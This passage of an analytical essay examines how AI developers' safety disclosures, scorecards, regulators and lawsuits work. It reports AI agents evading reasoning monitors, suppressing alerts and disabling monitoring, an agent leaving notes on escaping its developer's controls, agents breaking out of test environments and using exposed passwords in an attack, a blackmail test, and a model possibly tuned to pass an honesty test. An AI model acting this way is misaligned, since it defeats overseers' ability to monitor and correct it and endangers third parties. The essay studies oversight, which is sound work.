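Astra's safety documents also contained a finding that could easily be reported without its context, as the blackmail test was. OpenAI uses software to look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. It added that the evidence came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade the monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol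 to break safety restrictions. A headline saying that Astra can hide its thoughts would be roughly true but would omit both qualifications.

In his complaint against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that AI agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a later OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. The Associated Press included both findings in its account of the lawsuit.

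### Scorecards

The Midas Project mostly looks for promises that AI developers have broken. Other groups score every major developer on the same questions, which shows what each company has not disclosed and gives companies a reason to worry about how they rank.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose on topics such as training data, testing and how people use their models. Ten developers averaged 37 points in 2023. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit answers, and the average for 14 developers rose to 58. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions. This is some of the best evidence that AI developers respond to organised readers, although the researchers had to ask them directly.

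The average fell back to 40 in the December 2025 edition, with scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies, so the drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure. The index measures how fully a company explains the way it builds its models, so IBM's high score does not show that its models are safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, tries to grade safety itself. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade based on public documents and the company's survey answers. In December 2025, the highest grade among eight companies was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems at least as capable as humans. The panel can judge how good a safeguard is,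 which is not possible with yes-or-no questions, but the grades depend on which experts the Institute chooses. There is little evidence so far that a low grade has changed a company's conduct.

A third project, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the median developer 20 per cent for risk governance and 16 per cent for identifying risks. A developer that matched the best of its peers would have scored 75 and 47 per cent respectively. Developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, and published frameworks make that possible whether or not the public reads them.

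The same study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. SB 53 requires companies to justify such changes, which should help, although the companies write the justifications themselves.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Most scorecards check whether a developer has published something. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman examined the harder question of whether the published results justify the developer's claim that its model is safe enough. He looked at reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their tests for dangerous abilities. He found that the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety, and that the models seemed to do worryingly well on many of the tests. He also argued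 that the testers had not drawn out the models' full abilities, and that the companies shared too little for anyone else to judge how much this mattered.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 model has the kind of gap he meant. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

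The cybersecurity chapter of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is better in this respect. OpenAI names three tests, describes the weaknesses of each and explains that passing all three is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It also explains that the previous model fell short because its performance was too inconsistent. An outsider can follow that reasoning and argue with it, as the Midas Project did with another part of the card. One better chapter is weak evidence of a general improvement, and OpenAI may have written it for reasons unrelated to outside criticism.

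Two other studies looked at what the reports leave out. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers need these details to judge a claim such as "external experts tested the model", which could describe a week with full access or an afternoon with the public version. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, and called for more transparency where reporting is still limited.

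Outsiders have found numerical disclosures easier to use. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher could identify the conflict by comparing the two figures, and xAI's defence that the rule did not apply to a coding model was easy to understand and dispute. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have adjusted it until it passed this test, and the score is consistent with both.

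### AI Lab Watch and the case for organised reading

Reading every developer's documents takes a lot of work, and for some time one person did much of it. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a website that scored developers on their safety practices. Stein-Perlman described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me", and asked for help finding an institution to run it. He had originally wanted the site to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that it would not. He told a commenter that the site would still get little attention even if the amount increased a thousandfold.

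He later rebuilt the site and announced it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One commenter called it silly to turn guesswork into percentages. One of the site's designers answered that the numbers helped visitors find where companies differed most.

The project then stopped. In a notice preserved on a third-party copy of the site, Stein-Perlman wrote that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025 and that he might return or hand it over to someone else. He gave no reason in the notice. His forum profile lists the site under "Previously". The volunteer's dilemma predicts that such work will often go undone, and the work is especially fragile when it depends on one volunteer with no organisation behind him.

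Some AI safety researchers want an organisation dedicated to this work. They expect system cards to get worse by default. As models become more dangerous, developers will have stronger reasons to play down the risks, since a frank report could lead a government to slow them down. Developers will also keep more of their methods secret, so readers will have to take more on trust. If AI systems draft the cards, quality could fall for a while, because companies may start relying on drafts that are barely passable.

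The proposed organisation would publish a critical review of each new card. Its staff would check whether the conclusions follow from the test results and look for other explanations, such as the model recognising the test and behaving better than usual. They would send each section to relevant specialists, including the people who designed the tests, and keep a public list of improvements for developers to make. When a claim rests on private results, they would press developers to show transcripts and code to trusted outsiders.

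The forecast of decline is speculative, and its proponents accept that AI could also help developers test more thoroughly. But the case for reviews doesn't depend on that forecast. Stein-Perlman had already found large gaps in 2025, and a reviewer that handles every card would learn what to look for. Reviews might also improve a developer's own thinking, since its staff can sincerely believe a weak argument that nobody has challenged. However, the proposal leaves open who would pay, and a reviewer that depended on developers for money or access would have a reason to soften its criticism.

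### When criticism falls on the companies that publish

The same researchers warn that reviews could backfire. A developer will learn to publish less if it gets more criticism for a flawed card than a competitor gets for publishing nothing.

Suppose two developers find the same fault in their models. The first publishes it and loses $20 million in business after hostile headlines. The second says nothing and faces a 5 per cent chance that outsiders discover the fault, which would cost it $100 million. Its expected loss is $5 million, which is $15 million less than the first developer lost. Publishing is better for the company only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent or the penalty for concealment is much larger.

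The blackmail story fits this pattern, since the headlines were about Anthropic but the behaviour turned out to be common among its competitors' models. OpenAI had a similar experience with the GPT-5.3-Codex card. The Midas Project based its accusation largely on OpenAI's own note about ambiguity and the company's admission that its monitoring was limited, and would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had disclosed neither. The documents Bonta cited were also OpenAI's own, and the company's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major developer had identified.

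Critics can reduce the penalty for disclosure by asking about competitors as well. A reviewer who objects to an accident that one company disclosed could point out that its rivals have not said whether the same thing happened to them, and press them for an answer. This puts silent companies at more of a disadvantage, which the theory of unravelling also requires. But it is a lot to ask of a journalist on a deadline, who already has the facts for a story about the company that disclosed the accident.

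Developers also attract criticism when they make precise promises, as OpenAI did with a specific rule and xAI with a specific number. Gallagher describes how Anthropic avoided this exposure by publishing a separate, much thinner framework to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's core promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the same pressure would apply to any developer that grades its own models against a strict rule.

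If watchdogs ignore broken safety promises, the promises become worthless, but if they criticize only the companies that made precise promises, other companies will learn to be vague. Laws that set a minimum standard for safety frameworks would ease this problem, because developers could no longer avoid criticism by promising almost nothing.

### The findings that nobody reported

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed something and a journalist published it. They show that a disclosure in a long document can reach the public, but not how often this happens. If reporters covered four important findings from the 2025 and 2026 cards, those cards may have contained five such findings or 500.

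The successful cases probably also differ from the rest, because reporters prefer dramatic findings and it is easier to notice that a card is missing than that a study lacks a control group. The coverage also relied on a few people. Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote all three Fortune stories about OpenAI's frameworks, and each quotes Johnston. If either had been working on something else, the public might have heard less about the February dispute or the missing risk tiers.

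Researchers could measure the share of findings that reach the press by first asking specialists to mark the important findings in, say, 20 cards, and then searching the news to count how many had appeared in an article within a month. The specialists would need to work without knowing which findings had become famous, which is hard to arrange for findings like the blackmail test but easy enough for most of a card.

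Faults that no reader has noticed are harder to count, but their number can be estimated with a method biologists use for animals they have not seen. Suppose two groups independently review the same cards. The first finds 20 serious problems and the second finds 15, five of which are also on the first group's list. The second group has therefore caught a quarter of the first group's problems. If it catches about a quarter of all problems, there are roughly 60 in total. The two groups have found 30 different problems between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to spot the obvious problems, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

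## What regulators have done with the reports they receive

Estimating missed faults in this way requires someone to review every card. Such work can easily stop when it depends on one volunteer, as happened with AI Lab Watch. A legislature can instead make reading a paid job, Downs's usual remedy for free riding. In California, New York, Illinois and the EU, some of the developers' documents go to a public body, and Illinois will also require large developers to hire an auditor.

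### The offices that receive the filings

California's confidential filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. The Attorney General enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

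SB 53 requires the Office to review every incident report that developers submit. It does not require anyone, including the Attorney General's staff, to read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish.

The regular filings are few enough for one person to read. If Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX each sent a summary every quarter, the Office would receive 20 a year. It is harder to find staff who can judge a summary's quality, but the Office has hired at least one person with relevant experience, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53.

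Outsiders cannot yet tell what the Office has received. SB 53 requires the Office to publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed, but only from 1 January 2027.

The regulator may have received very few reports. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the act sets a high bar for reportable incidents, which mostly involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The July attack on Hugging Face exposed five customer datasets and is not known to have hurt anyone. The act also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if there are signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk and the behaviour is not what a test was designed to elicit. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July attack, the most alarming AI incident of the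 year, had to be reported.

The EU's AI Office receives the full Model Reports, which the public sees only in summary, if at all. Under the Code of Practice, developers should normally send the report by the time they put a model on the European market. They have two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

Europe's duty to report incidents has a similar gap, since paying a regulator to read reports solves the free-rider problem only for the reports it receives. In May 2026, OpenAI's models were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a code-hosting service, and in June they breached an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. The Institute thinks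 this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents count.

### Official actions since 2025

The table lists the main known actions by officials against frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, with the apparent cause of each.

| Date | Authority | Action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California Attorney General | Letter to OpenAI about children, talks with its chief executive | A lawsuit and reports of harm |
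| April 2026 | Florida Attorney General | Criminal investigation of OpenAI | A mass shooting |
| June 2026 | Florida Attorney General | Lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | The shooting, a teenager's death and other alleged harms |
| June 2026 | Trump administration | Limits on Anthropic's newest models, request to hold back GPT-5.6 | Security fears, exact evidence unknown |
| 3 August 2026 | 15 state attorneys general | Letter telling OpenAI to keep records and stop some tests | The Hugging Face attack |
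| August 2026 | European Commission | Requests for information | Unclear |
| September 2026 | California Attorney General | Investigation of OpenAI, with a subpoena on 30 September | The Hugging Face attack |
| Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several developers | Unknown |
| By November 2026 | At least eight states | Lawsuits over ChatGPT | Reported harm to users |
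| 16 November 2026 | California Attorney General | Lawsuit against OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and later incidents |

None of these actions is known to have begun because an official read a system card or a frontier AI framework. The best-documented attempt to start an SB 53 case from a system card is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It has led to no publicly known action, and no penalty under the act is publicly known.

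The list probably understates how much officials read. If the Office of Emergency Services read a quarterly summary and called the developer with a question, nobody outside would hear about it. Officials can also read a card, find nothing wrong and take no action. Lawsuits are public and usually follow visible harm, so a list made up largely of lawsuits will contain many incidents.

Most of the entries that don't concern hacking involve harm to individual users. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, discussed the case with Altman and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the gunman's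 violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit cites the shooting at Florida State University and the suicide of a 16-year-old user. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida also alleges that OpenAI's own documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes. It is unclear from that account whether the documents were published reports or internal files. If they were published, a safety report went unused for about three years before Florida cited it as evidence.

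The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, is harder to classify. One of its officials confirmed the inquiry to Reuters, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

### What 15 attorneys general read

The 3 August letter to OpenAI is the best record of what officials consulted, because it links to its sources. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote it less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the attack. They cited articles by Reuters, Tom's Hardware and the BBC, a technical timeline from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's post about the incident. They cited no system card, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 that summer and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved.

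The attorneys general sent their letter within days of OpenAI's frank post and drew on it. In several of their 11 requests to preserve documents, they quoted the post's description of the tests and of how the models had used exposed passwords. They also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test the post described.

But the post was about an event already in the news, so the attorneys general had a reason to look for it. Their most damaging material on earlier warnings came from Reuters. Its reporters had learned that an agent left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, apparently for later versions of itself, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Even a careful reader of system cards might not have found these facts, because some came from people inside OpenAI.

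### The one early intervention

In June 2026, federal officials acted on the possible harms of AI models without waiting for an accident. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, calls this a licensing scheme in practice. The arrangement was formally voluntary, and the Hoover Institution notes that the president's June order on sharing models with federal evaluators explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

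This is the kind of preventive action that supporters of disclosure hope for, and the two developers' cards may have contributed to it. Nobody outside the government can tell whether they did, because the testing programme is classified. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, complained that no developer knew what it had to show to get permission, and he thought the administration did not know either.

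Ball also wrote that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office with the most relevant expertise, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of this period. If so, the government made its most important decisions about frontier models while the officials best able to read the evidence could not work on it. Ball worked for one of the affected companies, which is a reason for some caution, but he agreed that the security concerns were serious.

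### Reports as evidence for later laws and lawsuits

Some supporters of SB 53 never expected officials to act on each report as it came out, but think the reports may still prove useful. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the act, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making developers produce evidence that legislators can use later.

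SB 53 is based on a working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which used developers' own disclosures as evidence. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that the group pointed to the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic had released the month before and had said might help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. The group also warned that AI was "on the cusp" of letting novices create biological threats, which is the phrase OpenAI had used in its o3 system card.

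The path from publication to action was unusually short here. Two developers published findings, a few experts read them within weeks, and a legislature passed a law the same year. But the experts had adopted a conclusion that OpenAI never properly explained, as Stein-Perlman complained about the o3 card. The resulting law also mostly requires developers to publish more, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would have predicted.

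Members of Congress have used disclosures in a similar way. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, the sponsors of a September 2026 Senate bill to make developers limit catastrophic risks cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted in weapons research. The commentary traces all of that month's burst of activity to the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure may have strengthened a bill that senators would have written anyway.

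Enforcers can test a company's published safety claims against the facts in court. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI misled the public. He says the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. His deception case would have been weaker without those public assurances.

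In California's first big case against a frontier developer, Bonta brought his claims of unfair competition and public nuisance under older laws, not under SB 53, the state's new disclosure law. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so he would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. He may have preferred the older laws because they have no catastrophe threshold and let him ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works.

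Private groups have taken the same route because SB 53 does not let them sue over a breach of its disclosure rules. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued five developers for unfair competition. The opening argument in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press reports, executives' public remarks and the document Anthropic filed with the SEC to sell shares. In that filing, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies may describe risks more frankly in such filings than in documents written for a product launch, because investors can sue over risks left out.

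The weakness of this position is that lawyers assemble the evidence after an accident. It can then be used to punish a developer and perhaps deter others, which is often enough for harms that money can repair. But it is a poor defence against the risks SB 53 was written for, such as an engineered pandemic. The Hugging Face attack did relatively little damage and led to several investigations, so developers and legislators had a chance to learn from it, but they may not get a similarly mild warning about biological weapons.

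### What investigators learned by asking

Bonta's investigation shows that a developer's public reports can omit most of the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Both figures come from the company. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that some may have been trivial. No court has ruled on the case yet, and OpenAI says it has been open with investigators.

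Bonta complains that OpenAI responded to a subpoena by sending his office mostly public material, such as blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, his legal power to ask questions got him a number that the public did not have, but few of the details he needed to understand it. An inspector with access to the company's systems would not have to rely on the documents it chose to send.

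Reading the details would also take many more staff. If an official needed ten hours to understand each of OpenAI's 80 incidents, reading them all would take that person about 20 working weeks. The Carnegie Endowment lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The current reporting threshold is so high that it excludes most warnings, but a low one could bury a serious warning among minor failures. The Office could handle a lower threshold by requiring a few fixed facts about every incident, such as whether the model reached an outside system, and asking for a full report only when the answers were worrying.

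### Paying somebody to check

Critics of the current laws think disclosure achieves little without inspection. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, complains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois leave developers "grading their own homework". It proposes an independent test of the model itself, like a crash test for a car, with CAISI and other experts deciding how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

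The Carnegie Endowment is more patient but agrees on the direction. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose and letting the state verify their claims, but concedes that California must strengthen its system for assessing models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. So far, the state has trusted companies' disclosures under the act much more than it has verified them. The mine-safety law, by contrast, could rely on publicity alone because inspectors had already established the facts.

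Governor Newsom has moved closer to the critics' position. In September 2026, he signed two laws, one that creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November, he released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Under these recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

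The panel wants developers to report more incidents to the state, and to report them sooner. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. None of this was law when Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, urged the public to support it shortly before legislators were due back on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to continue the work.

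Audits solve free riding directly, since the developer pays for the reading and the auditor has no colleague to leave it to. However, they can also discourage outsiders from reading. In the earlier example, the effort of reading a card offsets a quarter of what each of ten outsiders would gain from catching a serious fault, and there is a 21 per cent chance that nobody reads a given card. Suppose an auditor now reads every card but misses 10 per cent of serious faults. An outsider's reading then helps only when the auditor has missed something, so it is worth at most 10 per cent of the original gain, which is less than the effort it takes. All ten stop reading, and the share of serious faults that go unnoticed falls from 21 to 10 per cent. If the auditor misses 24 per cent, the outsiders still stop, and slightly more faults go unnoticed than with no auditor.

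The quality of the auditor therefore matters, and auditors have a reason to go easy on developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a state hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues.

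The panel's main proposals are to license auditors, so that the state could remove any who lacked independence or expertise, and to consider letting the state assign auditors to developers. Assignment would probably help more, because a developer could still drop a licensed auditor for writing a harsh report but could not replace an assigned one.

### Illinois as a test

The yearly audits in Illinois, which do not begin until 2028, will provide the first real evidence on whether auditors make disclosures more useful.

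An auditor could answer some questions that outside readers can't. For example, OpenAI's internal records should show whether the company privately assigned the risk tiers missing from its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A compliance audit would reveal much less about whether the tiers were sensible, and a developer could pass one shortly after weakening its framework.

Researchers will struggle to measure the audit's effect in the usual way because there will be no comparable group of large developers exempt from it, like the private mines that were exempt from the reporting rule. The large developers that Illinois covers also fall under California's law, and nearly all publish one set of documents for the whole country.

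Regulators could learn more by checking whether each failure an auditor finds was already visible in the developer's earlier publications. Suppose the first audits find 20 failures. If 15 were visible in the cards and frameworks, the documents were informative but too few people were reading them, so paying people to read them would be worthwhile even if those readers had no access to the company. If only two were visible, more readers would have made little difference, and legislators should focus on inspection.

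That comparison will depend on how much developers redact from the audit reports before publishing them. Someone will also have to read the reports, but a journalist can read a high-level summary much faster than a 120-page card, and can easily write a story about a violation the auditor found.
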